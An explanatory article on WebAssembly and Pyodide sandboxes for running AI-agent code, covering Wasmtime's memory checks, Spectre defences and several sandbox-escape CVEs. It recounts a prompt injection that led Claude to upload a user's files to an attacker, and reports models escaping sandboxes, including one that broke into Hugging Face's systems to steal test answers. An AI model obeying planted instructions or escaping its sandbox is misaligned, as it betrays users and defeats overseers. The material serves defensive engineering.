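# WebAssembly runtimes and Pyodide on servers as sandboxes for code written by AI models

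## What WebAssembly is and how agents use it to run code

WebAssembly, often shortened to Wasm, is a low-level instruction format. Compilers for C, Rust and many other languages can produce it, and the same file runs on any machine with a WebAssembly runtime. Browser makers designed it to run untrusted code from web pages without giving that code access to the visitor's files. Developers now also use it on servers as a sandbox, in which a program can compute freely but can access nothing outside except what the server's owner allows.

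AI agents are one reason for the interest in running WebAssembly on servers. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act. One of the most useful tools is a place to run code, because many questions are easier to answer by writing a short program and reading its output than by working through the numbers in prose. Running these programs is risky because each one is new, usually nobody reads it before it runs, and it runs on somebody's server.

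### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of last quarter's sales and asks for the top five products, much like a sample question in Mistral's *Analyze data*, a guide to that company's chat assistant. The application stores the file where code can read it and passes the question to the model. The model also needs the names of the columns. In ChatGPT, according to UCCS's *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a help page from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, the model reads the first several rows to get them. It then writes something like this, using pandas, the usual Python library for tables:

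```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
print(sales.groupby("product")["revenue"].sum().nlargest(5))
```

So far the model has only produced text. The host, meaning both the application and the machine it runs on, has to run the code. The program that the host runs inside the sandbox is called the guest. The host starts a Python interpreter to run the three lines and collects the output. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a service that returns the printed output, any error messages and a number showing whether the program succeeded to the model. If the column turns out to be called "Product name", the program stops with an error, which the model can read before writing a second version. Once the output looks right, the model writes a sentence or two for the user.

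The companies restrict the environment in which this loop runs. Anthropic gives each container one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection, and OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that the Python environment cannot make web requests. Anthropic's service uses Linux containers, not WebAssembly, but the loop would be the same with either.

### What can go wrong

In the simplest design, the application passes the model's text straight to `eval`, Python's built-in function for running text as code. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* calls this a significant security risk when it happens on the server. The text runs with every permission the application has, including access to its passwords and other users' data.

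The danger in agent-written code is often an honest mistake. *AgentBay* (2025), which presents a sandbox for agents, lists bugs, infinite loops, resource leaks and commands that delete files among the faults of such code. Even an accidental infinite loop can take a server out of service. In the documentation for its agent library smolagents, Hugging Face rates the risk of a model writing a harmful command by mistake as low, though people have seen models attempt dangerous commands.

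In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in data that the model will read, such as a cell in the sales spreadsheet, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a real case in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that ran inside a full virtual machine. A file in the user's folder carried hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's own service. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The attack did not have to break out of the virtual machine, because the network filter allowed connections to Anthropic, which the product needs in order to work. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token. Any kind of sandbox has this limit, because it controls what the guest can reach but cannot distinguish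 good uses of that access from bad ones.

A capable model may also try to escape its sandbox without any attacker involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task they had been given. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who has followed sandboxing for years, recounts on his weblog that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, being tested with its safeguards off, broke out of its sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, thought an openly available model from 2025 could have done the same with the right software around it, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. The quality of the sandbox matters whether the escape is explained by the model's ability or by the sandbox's weakness. Users of a public service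 may also deliberately ask for hostile code, so the service must protect its other customers as well as itself.

An operator can't rely on model training, human approval or text filters to stop every bad program before it runs. Training helps. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic puts the success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt, but at 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. Attacks can succeed far more often when the malicious text arrives through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee was tricked into pasting in a prompt, and Claude sent out stored credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Human approval is also a weak check, since users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted about 93% of permission requests. Filtering the Python text is unreliable too. NVIDIA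 points out that a rule which blocks Python's `os` module may miss `subprocess`, or miss ways to reach either module through the internals of another library.

WebAssembly competes with several other ways of enclosing a program. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. gVisor is a container runtime that handles a program's system calls (its requests to the kernel) itself, so few reach the host's kernel. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel. Both gVisor and microVMs address the weakness of sharing a kernel. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that a kernel flaw could let a program escape its container, and recommends gVisor or a separate virtual machine where that risk matters.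 *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists WebAssembly engines alongside these tools as a place to run untrusted agent code.

### Modules, runtimes and host functions

Processors run machine code, which differs from one processor family to the next. WebAssembly is one level above machine code. W3C's *WebAssembly Specification* (2019), which sets out version 1.0 of the standard, defines it as a safe, portable, low-level code format and adds that it makes no assumptions specific to the Web. It can therefore run on a server without a browser.

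WebAssembly code comes in modules. A module is a compact binary file that holds functions, a list of the outside functions it needs (its imports), and a list of its own functions that outside code may call (its exports). The instructions are simple. To add two numbers, a function pushes both onto a stack, then executes an add instruction that replaces them with their sum.

The software that turns a module into a running program is the runtime. It works through these steps:

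1. It validates the module. Without running anything, it goes through every function and checks that each instruction will find the right number and type of values on the stack, and that each direct call leads to a function that exists. If an add instruction could find only one number waiting, the whole module fails and never runs.
2. It compiles the valid module to machine code for the processor at hand, with protection that keeps the guest's reads and writes inside a block of memory set aside for it.
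3. It connects each import to a function that the host supplies.
4. It calls one of the exports, and the guest starts.

The host decides what the guest may do when it connects the imports. WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file, sending data over a network or reading the clock, so the guest can do these things only by calling host functions, which the host supplies through the imports. If the host supplies none, the guest can only use processor time and memory and return a result, as long as the runtime is free of flaws. A process in a container, by contrast, can make system calls to a kernel by default, and the operator has to block the dangerous ones.

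Most programs need access to files and a clock. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of functions for files, networking, clocks and random numbers, so each host doesn't have to invent its own. A host can provide only some of these functions, or limit file access to a single directory.

### Why Python brings its interpreter along

A compiler can turn a Rust program directly into a WebAssembly module. Python is harder to compile because, as Willison (2026) explains in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, features such as `eval()` run code that may not exist until the program is running, so a full interpreter must be present throughout. The usual solution is to compile the interpreter instead. CPython, the standard interpreter, is written mostly in C, which compiles to WebAssembly.

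The model's three lines therefore never become WebAssembly instructions. They enter the sandbox as text, and the interpreter inside reads them and carries them out. When the second line opens `sales.csv`, the interpreter calls a host function, and the host's settings determine whether there is such a file to open. Even Python code that gets around every rule of the Python language still runs inside the WebAssembly module.

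There are two common ways to set this up on a server.

The first approach uses Wasmtime, which its developer, the Bytecode Alliance, describes as a standalone runtime for WebAssembly outside the Web. Wasmtime can run as a command-line program or as a library within another application. The host application loads the library, gives it a Python interpreter compiled for WASI, and grants access to the files or functions the task needs. This setup uses no JavaScript. Willison's own package works this way with MicroPython, a small Python implementation for microcontrollers.

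The other arrangement uses Pyodide, which is CPython compiled to WebAssembly with a set of tools called Emscripten. Michael Droettboom created it at Mozilla in 2018 so that people could do scientific computing in a browser. Emscripten's output relies on JavaScript to supply what an operating system normally would, so the project offers Pyodide for browsers and for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Pyodide's main attraction is that the project has already ported libraries such as NumPy, pandas, SciPy and Matplotlib, so the spreadsheet program can run in it. NVIDIA recommends sending the model's Python to Pyodide in the user's own browser, which protects the server because the code never runs there. This works well for drawing a chart, but less well when an agent has to read each result before its next step, perhaps overnight with no browser open, so developers also run Pyodide on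 the server.

Willison's *Running Python code in a Pyodide sandbox via Deno* (May 2023) describes a Python application that starts Deno, an alternative to Node.js, as a separate process. The application sends the untrusted code to that process as a line of text, and a short script there passes it to Pyodide and writes the result back. Deno suits this use because it lets the operator specify which files and network addresses a script may use. These limits matter because Python code in Pyodide can call JavaScript. Willison's first version let the Deno process read any file on the machine, and he had to experiment to restrict it to the script and Pyodide's own files. Hugging Face later added a similar combination to smolagents, in version 1.20.

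Deno is also a problem for new projects because its team announced on 9 October 2026 that Cloudflare was buying the company and that their work on the Deno runtime would end after one more year of monthly fixes. Node.js has had a comparable permission system, declared stable, since January 2025, but Willison notes that it can only switch the network on or off, not allow particular addresses.

### Python source or a compiled module

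In both arrangements the model supplies Python source and the module is always the same interpreter, so the operator can choose that module, test it and compile it once. A model's program can also be compiled into its own module. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) presents TOOLPRO, a system in which the model writes a program that combines several calls to a web service. The server reduces the program to a restricted form, compiles it to WebAssembly and runs it. The module gets only one host function, and every call to the service must go through it, so the server can check each call.

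The operator has to trust the compiler more when each request brings a new module than when the interpreter is fixed. With a fixed interpreter, hostile text can only affect how existing machine code runs. With a new module for each request, the model, or anyone who has planted instructions in its data, can influence what the compiler receives and look for inputs that it handles wrongly. The distinction is less clear for Pyodide, because Python code that can reach JavaScript may be able to load more modules from there.

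### What a developer wants from a sandbox

Willison maintains Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring and publishing data, and he wanted its users and its AI agent to be able to run small pieces of Python without putting the rest of the application at risk. In June 2026, after several years of trying different approaches, Willison wrote down what he needs:

1. **Easy installation.** The sandbox installs from PyPI, Python's public package index, along with everything it depends on, and users of his software take no extra steps.
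2. **Limits on memory and processor time.** A loop that makes a string longer for ever must not crash the application or the computer.
3. **Control over files.** The code sees no files at all, or only those that the host has listed for reading or for writing.
4. **Control over the network.** All communication goes through a layer that the host fully controls.
5. **Host functions.** The application can expose selected features of its own to the code inside.
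6. **Robustness, support and clear documentation.** Willison had lost count of the sandbox projects whose own pages warned that nobody was actively maintaining them.

He does not ask for pandas or any other library with parts written in C. Reformatting a little JSON does not require them, but answering the sales question requires pandas. MicroPython includes only a small subset of even Python's standard library.

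## How WebAssembly confines a program's memory and control flow

Willison's limits on files and the network are only useful if the guest can't get around them. When an application loads Wasmtime as a library, the guest's machine code runs in the same operating-system process as the application, so the processor's usual separation between processes doesn't keep them apart. A guest that could write anywhere in that process, or jump to any instruction in it, could bypass every limit. WebAssembly prevents both through its rules for what a module may contain and how a runtime must execute it.

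### Validation

WebAssembly has few types for the runtime to check before a module runs: 32- and 64-bit integers and floating-point numbers, a 128-bit vector, and references to things such as functions or host objects. References are opaque, according to version 3.0 of the standard, which W3C (2026) published in May. A guest can store a reference and pass it on, but it cannot see how the runtime represents it.

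*Soundness*, an appendix to the WebAssembly specification, states two theorems that rely on these checks. Preservation means that when a program in a valid state takes a step, the new state is also valid. Progress means that a program in a valid state either has finished or can take another step. Together they imply that a valid module runs forever, stops with an error, or returns a result of the declared type, and that it accesses only memory it has explicitly defined.

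The theorems apply to the rules as written, so they do not cover a compiler that translates a rule wrongly. They also hold only if host functions obey certain restrictions, such as never shrinking a guest's memory or altering one of its functions.

### Linear memory

A guest keeps its strings, arrays and other data in linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. A pointer in a C program becomes a position in this block. Only the runtime holds the real address of byte zero, called the base, and it adds the base to each position when the guest reads or writes. Positions can't be negative, so the guest can only get outside the block by giving a position that is too large, and the runtime must catch every one that is.

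The module sets the starting size of linear memory, and the guest can request more while it runs, normally in pages of 64 KiB. New memory contains only zeros. The program's code is stored outside linear memory. A guest can write any bytes into linear memory, but WebAssembly has no instruction for jumping to them, which rules out the old attack of injecting machine code as data and then running it.

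### Calls and returns

When one function calls another, the processor needs a record of where to resume afterwards. Native programs keep this return address on the stack, near their variables, and a classic attack replaces it by writing past the end of a variable. Wasmtime's *Security* explains that WebAssembly return addresses are in memory that only the runtime can access. Such a write can't reach simple variables either. But the compiler puts arrays, and any variable whose address the program uses, on a second stack in linear memory, which the guest can overwrite.

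A direct call identifies a function by its number, which the runtime has already checked during validation. A branch can only lead to a marked point in the same function. In an indirect call, the program chooses the target as it runs, so the runtime has to check it then. A Python interpreter makes indirect calls constantly, for instance to reach the C function that adds two objects of a particular kind. Native code would load the function's address from memory and jump to it, but a WebAssembly guest supplies an index into a table of functions. The runtime checks that the index is within the table and that the function there has the type the calling instruction expects. If both checks pass, the function starts from its beginning.

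The type check is coarse because WebAssembly has so few types that many functions share the same one. Someone who can change the index can therefore still redirect a call to another function of the same type. WebAssembly's *Security* notes that the Clang compiler can add a finer check based on the types in the C source, with a small overhead for each indirect call.

### Traps

A failed check causes a trap, which immediately stops the guest and returns control to the host. Reading outside linear memory, dividing an integer by zero, calling a function of the wrong type and using up the protected call stack all cause traps. The guest cannot catch a trap, so a trap stops the Python interpreter itself. The unexpected column name in the spreadsheet example instead raises a Python exception, which the interpreter handles inside the guest.

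Wasmtime relies on the processor to detect some of these errors. When a program accesses an address with no memory behind it, the processor raises a fault, which the operating system passes on as a signal. That signal would normally kill the process. Wasmtime handles it and turns it into a trap, according to *Struct Config*, a reference page for the runtime's settings.

### Checking a load

A load instruction reads a value from linear memory. It works out where to read as follows:

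effective address = index + constant offset

The guest computes the index while running, and the offset is written into the instruction. If the index is the position of a record, the offset might select the field that starts 8 bytes into it. In an ordinary 32-bit memory, both numbers are at most 2^32 − 1. WebAssembly's specification requires the runtime to add them without wrapping around, so the sum can need 33 bits but stays below 2^33, or 8 GiB. If the sum wrapped at 2^32, a huge index plus a small offset would produce a small, valid address, and the mistake would go unnoticed.

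The simplest protection is to compare the address with the current size of the memory before every load and store. Wasmtime's tuning guide reports that programs take 1.2 to 1.8 times as long with these explicit checks. Wasmtime avoids most of them by reserving far more address space than the guest is using. Reserved addresses take up no physical memory until the runtime makes them usable.

On a 64-bit machine, the current documentation from the Bytecode Alliance gives a default reservation of 4 GiB, followed by a guard region of 32 MiB that always stays unmapped. Suppose the guest has 1 MiB of memory at the moment:

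```
0         1 MiB                        4 GiB          4 GiB + 32 MiB
| usable  | reserved, not yet usable   | guard region |
```

Here are four loads from that memory:

| Index | Constant offset | Effective address | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 1,008 | Usable memory, so the load succeeds |
| 2,000,000 | 8 | 2,000,008 | Reserved space, so the processor faults and the guest traps |
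| 4,294,967,295 | 8 | 4,294,967,303 | Seven bytes into the guard region, so the guest traps |
| 4,294,967,295 | 67,108,864 (64 MiB) | 4,362,076,159 | Almost 32 MiB beyond the guard region |

The first three loads need no explicit check. With an offset of 8, even the largest possible index leads to an address in the reservation or the guard region, so the processor catches every out-of-bounds access. The fourth load has an offset large enough to reach past the guard region, where the host may keep other data. Because the offset is part of the instruction, the compiler can identify this case in advance and add a comparison, which runs even when the index is small. Offsets this large are very rare, so these checks slow programs down little. A host can also choose a 4 GiB guard region, which makes even these checks unnecessary but uses about twice as much address space.

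Some other settings bring the explicit checks back. A host might choose a smaller reservation because address space can limit how many guests fit on one system, as a developer noted in an issue archived by the Bytecode Alliance (2023). On 32-bit machines, the default reservation is 10 MiB. A module can also declare a memory whose size is counted in single bytes. The processor can only protect whole pages, so it cannot detect an access one byte past the end of such a memory.

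Memories with 64-bit addresses always need explicit checks. The method above works because every possible 32-bit index falls within a region small enough to reserve. A 64-bit index can reach any address in the process, including the host's own data, and no reservation could cover that range. The guard region still makes some checks unnecessary. If a program reads at x + 8 and x + 16, one check on x is enough, because an access slightly past the end will hit the guard.

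### Wasmtime's further layers

Wasmtime also has protections that the standard doesn't require, in case there is a mistake in the ones that it does.

The first is Rust, the language Wasmtime is written in. Its compiler rejects many memory errors before a program can run. Rust lets programmers bypass these rules in blocks marked `unsafe`, and a runtime that manages raw memory can't avoid such blocks entirely. In *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the Bytecode Alliance says it restricts its use of `unsafe` code and tests all of it with Miri, a tool that detects invalid memory operations.

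There is also a guard region in front of linear memory. A correct program can never reach it, but a compiler error might treat a large positive offset as negative and produce an address before the base. Wasmtime's security page gives the size of this region as 2 GB, while the newer settings reference gives it the same size as the guard region at the end, which is 32 MiB by default. A 32-bit number misread in this way can point up to 2 GiB backwards, so a 32 MiB region catches only the errors that land closest to the base. Errors in the other direction can also miss the guard region. GitHub's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8*, an older advisory, describes a compiler bug that allowed accesses about 34 GB past the base, when the default protection covered 6 GB.

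Wasmtime protects the native stack in a similar way. It checks explicitly for guests that nest function calls too deeply, and uses guard pages as a backup. If a guest reaches those pages, Wasmtime aborts the whole process, including the host application. This could interrupt the service for everyone, but it is safer than continuing after such a serious error.

Finally, after a guest finishes, Wasmtime clears the guest's memory, its tables and the runtime's records about it where it can. This reduces the risk that a later guest will find data left by an earlier one.

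### Spectre

A correct bounds check can still leak information. Modern processors predict the result of a comparison and start executing the instructions that follow before the comparison finishes. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but the work leaves traces in the processor's cache, which a program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. Spectre attacks use these traces to read data that the program was never allowed to load.

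Wasmtime protects three kinds of operation when the processor executes code speculatively: looking up a function in a table, choosing among several branches, and explicit bounds checks on memory. After a bounds check, it adds an instruction that replaces the address with zero if the check failed, even during speculation. Memories that rely on guard regions have no comparison for the processor to mispredict. A maintainer explained in a discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance (2024) that an out-of-bounds 32-bit offset will land in the guard region even on a mispredicted path.

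These defences are partial, and Wasmtime's developers describe theirs as basic. Some Spectre attacks train the processor to mispredict where an indirect call will go. The developers are adding hardware checks on control flow, but according to a comment archived by the Bytecode Alliance (2022), these don't really help against such attacks, because on most processors they raise no error during speculative execution. The WebAssembly standard leaves the problem to the host, so an operator who runs guests for competing customers in one process, next to the application's passwords, relies on protection that the standard doesn't guarantee.

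### A leak between two guests

A service that starts thousands of short programs can save time by reusing memory. Wasmtime's pooling allocator sets aside memory slots in advance and gives each new guest a free one. When the runtime reuses a slot, it must ensure that the new guest can reach only its own part of the slot.

In April 2026 the Bytecode Alliance disclosed that this could fail. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34988* (2026) traces the flaw to Wasmtime's allocator and compiler, which used different tests for the same condition. In some configurations the allocator skipped resetting the slot's memory permissions as unnecessary, even though the compiler had left out explicit checks and relied on those permissions to stop stray access. A read past the end of the new guest's memory could then return data from the previous guest instead of causing a trap. In a service that analyses spreadsheets, one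 customer's program might have read another customer's sales figures.

The default settings were safe, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-34988* (2026), which lists the fixed versions as 36.0.7, 42.0.2 and 43.0.1. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31691* (2026) lists a guard region of zero bytes and a reservation smaller than 4 GiB among the conditions for the flaw. An operator might well choose such settings to fit more guests on a machine. The Bytecode Alliance rated the flaw low, at 2.3 out of 10, while Positive Technologies lists a medium score of 6.3. Either rating seems reasonable given how unusual the settings were, but a service that used them could have lost the data it was meant to protect.

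### Bugs inside the guest

WebAssembly protects the host from the guest but does much less to protect the guest from its own bugs. Its designers wrote in their original paper that a faulty program could at worst "make a mess of the data in its own memory".

*Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) argued that this understated the danger. Linear memory holds the guest's second stack, its fixed data and its heap (the area for data created as the program runs) side by side with no gaps. If a C program writes past the end of an array, it silently overwrites whatever comes next. Native programs can mark fixed data as read-only, leave unmapped pages between regions and place the regions at random addresses. Linear memory has none of these defences, so some attacks that no longer work on native programs work again in WebAssembly, and a program can even overwrite text that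 its source code treats as constant.

The researchers wrote vulnerable example programs and complete attacks on them for browsers, Node.js and a standalone runtime. They also examined real programs from the web and a standard set of large C and C++ programs. In these real programs, a third of the functions used the unprotected stack in linear memory, and about half could be the target of an indirect call whose index came from linear memory.

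An engineer on Firefox's WebAssembly engine replied in wingolog's *On "binary security of WebAssembly"* (2020). He was sceptical at first but accepted the main findings. He advised against shipping programs in languages that allow such errors, or at least against giving those programs access to dangerous functions such as JavaScript's `eval`. He considered safe Rust a complete fix for this kind of bug, but conceded that running C and C++ is one of WebAssembly's main purposes and that some buggy programs will always get through.

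Later work suggests the problem persists. *Securing Stack Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (2024) found that linear memory still lacked memory permissions and random placement, and *WADE* (2026) lists heap corruption and redirected calls among the attacks that remain possible inside a guest. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Webassembly Security* page reports that the university's testing tool, Wemby, found several such bugs on websites, including one on Zoom's platform.

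The risk of memory corruption from an AI agent's Python code comes mainly from the underlying libraries. Ordinary Python does not let a program write past the end of a list, but the interpreter and much of NumPy and pandas are written in C. A damaged or malicious file could trigger a bug in one of these libraries and corrupt the interpreter's memory. The bug would still be present in the sandbox, but the damage would stay within the guest unless the host used the guest's output without checking it.

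Memory corruption inside the guest becomes serious when the operator relies on something there. A rule enforced by Python code in the guest may stop working, and a password or another user's data in the same memory may leak. If the operator already assumes that the model's code may be hostile, corruption gives an attacker little new, since hostile code can call the permitted host functions anyway. Giving each user a fresh guest and keeping secrets in the host avoids most of these problems.

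A guest's output can also harm the host. *WALMA* (Draissi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found thousands of websites that took WebAssembly data an attacker could influence and passed it to places where a browser might run it as code. A server takes the same risk if it inserts a guest's output into a web page or a command without checking it.

Two approaches aim to protect the guest itself. *CAGE* (Fink, 2024) uses a feature of Arm processors that tags pieces of memory and stops a program when a pointer's tag doesn't match. It works with unmodified programs and slows them by less than 5.8%, but it requires a processor with that feature. WALMA turns snapshots of linear memory into greyscale images and trains a neural network to recognise corruption. It was 95–100% accurate on four of five test programs and raised no false alarms on any of them. Checking at every call to the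 host made programs take 1.07 to 1.69 times as long. The network needs training for each program and misses changes to a single byte. It did worst on a program whose memory looks disordered even when uncorrupted. A Python interpreter that runs a different script each time might be hard to check for the same reason.

### The code that has to be correct

The host's safety depends on the following code:

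- **The validator**, which must reject every module that breaks the rules.
- **The compiler**, Cranelift or Winch in Wasmtime's case. One wrong instruction can remove the protection described above, as several compiler errors have done.
- **The rest of the runtime**, which sets up memory and tables, handles traps and clears slots for reuse. The leak between pooled guests came partly from here.
- **The host functions**, including those for files. They run with the host's permissions and have to check whatever the guest passes to them.
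- **The operating-system kernel and the processor**, which keep the guard regions inaccessible and report the faults.

When the Wasmtime team searched for flaws in early 2026, it concentrated on Wasmtime's compilers and the parts of the runtime that use `unsafe` Rust, which it considers the most sensitive. These areas do not include the Python interpreter, its C libraries or the compiler that produced the module. Bugs in those components may make the guest give wrong answers, but validation and the runtime's checks still apply to the module.

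A program in a container runs as ordinary machine code, and the processor and kernel keep its memory separate from that of other processes. This separation doesn't depend on a compiler being correct. However, the kernel must safely handle every system call that the operator hasn't blocked, with any arguments the program passes, and Linux has several hundred system calls.

A WebAssembly guest can reach the kernel only through host functions, so an operator who supplies just two or three exposes far less kernel code to attack. But the operator has to trust a compiler and a runtime, and a flaw in either may let an attacker into the host application's process. If that process runs in a container or a virtual machine, an attacker who breaks out of WebAssembly still has to get past the kernel or the virtual machine to reach the rest of the server.

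## Compiler errors that let a program out

Processors have no built-in support for linear memory or function tables. WebAssembly's protections exist only as instructions that the compiler puts into the guest's machine code, such as adding the base to a position or checking a function's type before calling it. If the compiler leaves one out, or writes an instruction that computes a slightly different number, a module can pass validation and still read the host's memory. *Security and correctness in Wasmtime* (2022), an article by the runtime's developers, states that WebAssembly's security properties hold only if the runtime's implementation is correct.

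A miscompilation is a compiler error that makes the machine code behave differently from what the module specifies. Most miscompilations do not endanger the host. In 2023, Wasmtime gave wrong results on x86-64 (Intel and AMD) processors for one instruction that shifts the bits of two numbers at once. GitHub's advisory *GHSA-gw5p-q8mj-p7gh* states that memory sandboxing still held, but treats the error as a security issue. Wasmtime's current policy, *What is considered a security vulnerability?*, is narrower and treats a wrong value as an ordinary bug as long as its effects stay inside the sandbox. An uncaught out-of-bounds access or a jump to an unchecked location counts as a vulnerability. The policy also tells hosts to check whatever a guest returns, even if they wrote the guest themselves.

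### From module to machine code

Cranelift is the compiler that Wasmtime uses by default. Mozilla's *A New Backend for Cranelift, Part 1* (2020) describes most of its design, which works roughly like this:

1. Cranelift translates each function into an intermediate form, a small instruction set that belongs to no real processor. Every value in it has its own number and never changes. One WebAssembly load becomes several instructions here, including the bounds check if the load needs one.
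2. It selects machine instructions for the processor at hand.
3. It assigns the values to registers, the small number of slots in which a processor holds the numbers it is working on. When the registers run out, it moves some values to memory and reloads them later.
4. It fills in the destinations of jumps, which depend on where all the other code has ended up, and writes out the finished bytes. The source code of Docs.rs' *cranelift-codegen 0.86.1* calls this last job "fixups".

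Escapes have come from the numbering of values, from instruction selection, from the handling of registers and from the filling-in of jumps.

Instruction selection is easy to get wrong because Cranelift tries to combine several intermediate instructions into one machine instruction. In Mozilla's example, a function shifts one number left by 21 bits and subtracts the result from another. ARM64, the processor family in phones, Apple's computers and many cloud servers, has an instruction that does both, so Cranelift emits one instruction where a simpler compiler would emit two. The merged instruction has to give the same result as the original pair for every possible input, including those that no ordinary program would produce but an attacker would look for.

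The machine-level form differs for each processor family, as *A primer on code generation in Cranelift* (2021) explains. An error in the ARM64 rules can therefore leave x86-64 servers unaffected, and vice versa.

Cranelift's developers expect hostile input. According to the project's home page, Bytecode Alliance's *Cranelift*, they deliberately leave out some risky optimisations and keep the compiler to about 200,000 lines of code, compared with more than 20 million for LLVM, the compiler framework used by Clang and Rust.

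Winch, Wasmtime's other compiler, reads each function once and translates each WebAssembly instruction directly into machine code, with no intermediate form. It assigns registers in rotation and, if the one it needs is taken, saves all the current values to memory, according to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 35 Brings AArch64 Support in Winch*. Compilers of this kind are called baseline compilers, and *Whose baseline compiler is it anyway?* (2023) finds that the fast ones for WebAssembly all share one basic algorithm. Winch compiles faster than Cranelift, but the code it produces runs more slowly. Bytecode Alliance's *Winch* lists "simple to verify by looking" among the design principles, meaning that a reader should be able to see which machine instructions each WebAssembly instruction produces. Winch uses Cranelift's code to write the final machine instructions, so an error in that code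 could affect both compilers.

### Addresses of the wrong width

An ordinary WebAssembly memory address has 32 bits, but a register on a modern server has 64. The compiler has to make sure the upper half of the register holds the correct value when the address is added to the base address of the program's memory. Cranelift had errors in this step in 2021 and 2023, and Winch had one that was published in April 2026.

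Fastly, which runs its customers' WebAssembly modules on its own servers, found the 2021 error. Fastly's *Defense in depth* traces it to values that Cranelift had moved to memory. In rare cases, Cranelift reloaded a 32-bit position as a signed number, so a position above 2^31 became negative and the guest could reach up to 2 GiB in front of its linear memory. Fastly had placed the guests' memories more than 4 GiB apart, so no guest could reach another's memory. But its runtime kept important records just in front of each memory, and an attacker could have started with those.

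The first sign was a handful of crashes at addresses that no guest should have been able to reach. They came from a module belonging to a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, who was using the service for security research by agreement. Fastly's engineers built a working attack to learn what it required, then scanned every module that customers had uploaded while the bug was present. None could have used it. The RustSec notice, which Deps.rs reproduces, gives Cranelift 0.73.0 as the affected version. (RustSec is the security database for Rust software.)

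The 2023 error, which let guests reach far past the guard region, came from instruction selection on x86-64. Programs often multiply an index by 2, 4 or 8 to find an array item, and a single x86-64 load instruction can include this multiplication. A WebAssembly guest multiplies in 32 bits and discards any overflow, but the combined instruction multiplied in 64 bits and kept it. If the index is 3,000,000,000 and each item takes 8 bytes, the product is 24,000,000,000. In 32 bits this wraps to 2,525,163,520, which can lie inside a 4 GiB memory, but the faulty code accessed byte 24,000,000,000.

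The flaw affected default settings, and RustSec's *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'* rates it critical. Hosts that couldn't update could enlarge the guard region to 64 GiB, though they could then run fewer guests. According to the GitHub advisory, hosts could not reliably tell whether anyone had already exploited the flaw, because a stray access that hit unmapped memory looked like an ordinary trap.

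In April 2026 the Wasmtime team disclosed a closely related error on ARM64, CVE-2026-34971, which it had found while searching the code with language models. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, the cause was again a rule for merging a shift into a load. The rule tested the size of the shift incorrectly, so Cranelift sometimes merged operations that it should have kept separate. The machine code then calculated the address twice, once for the bounds check and once for the load. The check could pass on the correct address, which had wrapped round to a small number, while the load used a much larger one. A guest could use this to read and write any memory in the host's process.

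Several things have to be true at once for this to happen:

- The host runs on ARM64 and uses Cranelift from Wasmtime 32.0.0 or later, the version in which, according to the Bytecode Alliance, the error first appeared.
- The guest has a memory with 64-bit addresses. Wasmtime allows these by default, but a module with an ordinary 32-bit memory is not affected.
- The host has switched off the Spectre defences. It may have done so without meaning to, because switching off the use of processor signals for traps switches off the Spectre defences too.

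Hosts with default settings were safe because they had the Spectre defences on, and Cranelift never generates the faulty form of load with those defences on. This is probably because the defences put an extra instruction between the shift and the load, to replace the address with zero after a failed check, so the merging rule no longer applies. Wasmtime's developers had added that instruction to stop a different kind of attack, and it was only by luck that it also prevented this one. RustSec's *Miscompiled guest heap access enables sandbox escape on aarch64 Cranelift* scores the flaw 9.0 out of 10, which measures the damage where the conditions hold and is little indication of how many hosts meet them.

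On the same day, the team published CVE-2026-34987, an escape from code compiled by Winch. RustSec's *Wasmtime with Winch compiler backend may allow a sandbox-escaping memory access* also scores it 9.0. Winch's code relied on the upper half of a register being zero whenever the register held a 32-bit memory offset, but sometimes it wasn't. According to JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1361*, the first working demonstration on ARM64 could reach 32 KiB before the start of the linear memory and about 4 GiB after it. Neither larger guard regions nor explicit bounds checks prevented this, and variants of the attack might reach any address in the process. Winch makes the same assumption on x86-64, but the problem there is theoretical and a guest may not be able to exploit it. No Winch setting avoids the flaw, so a host has to update Wasmtime or switch to Cranelift.

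This result is disappointing for a compiler designed to be easy to check by eye. The problem is probably in how the instructions interact, since the code for one can look right by itself but depend on an earlier one having cleared half a register.

Operators who compile strangers' modules may still have good reason to prefer Winch, because Cranelift compiles some modules very slowly. In a developers' discussion archived in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2026), a user reported valid modules of about 12 MB that took Cranelift some 20 seconds and 12 GB of memory to compile, even with optimisation off. A simpler method of assigning registers cut this to 0.15 seconds and 0.9 GB. Chris Fallin, a Cranelift developer, replied that anyone who needs compile time to grow only in proportion to module size should almost certainly use Winch, because other parts of Cranelift can slow down in the same way.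 Wasmtime's policy does not class slow compilation as a vulnerability, so operators have to limit it themselves.

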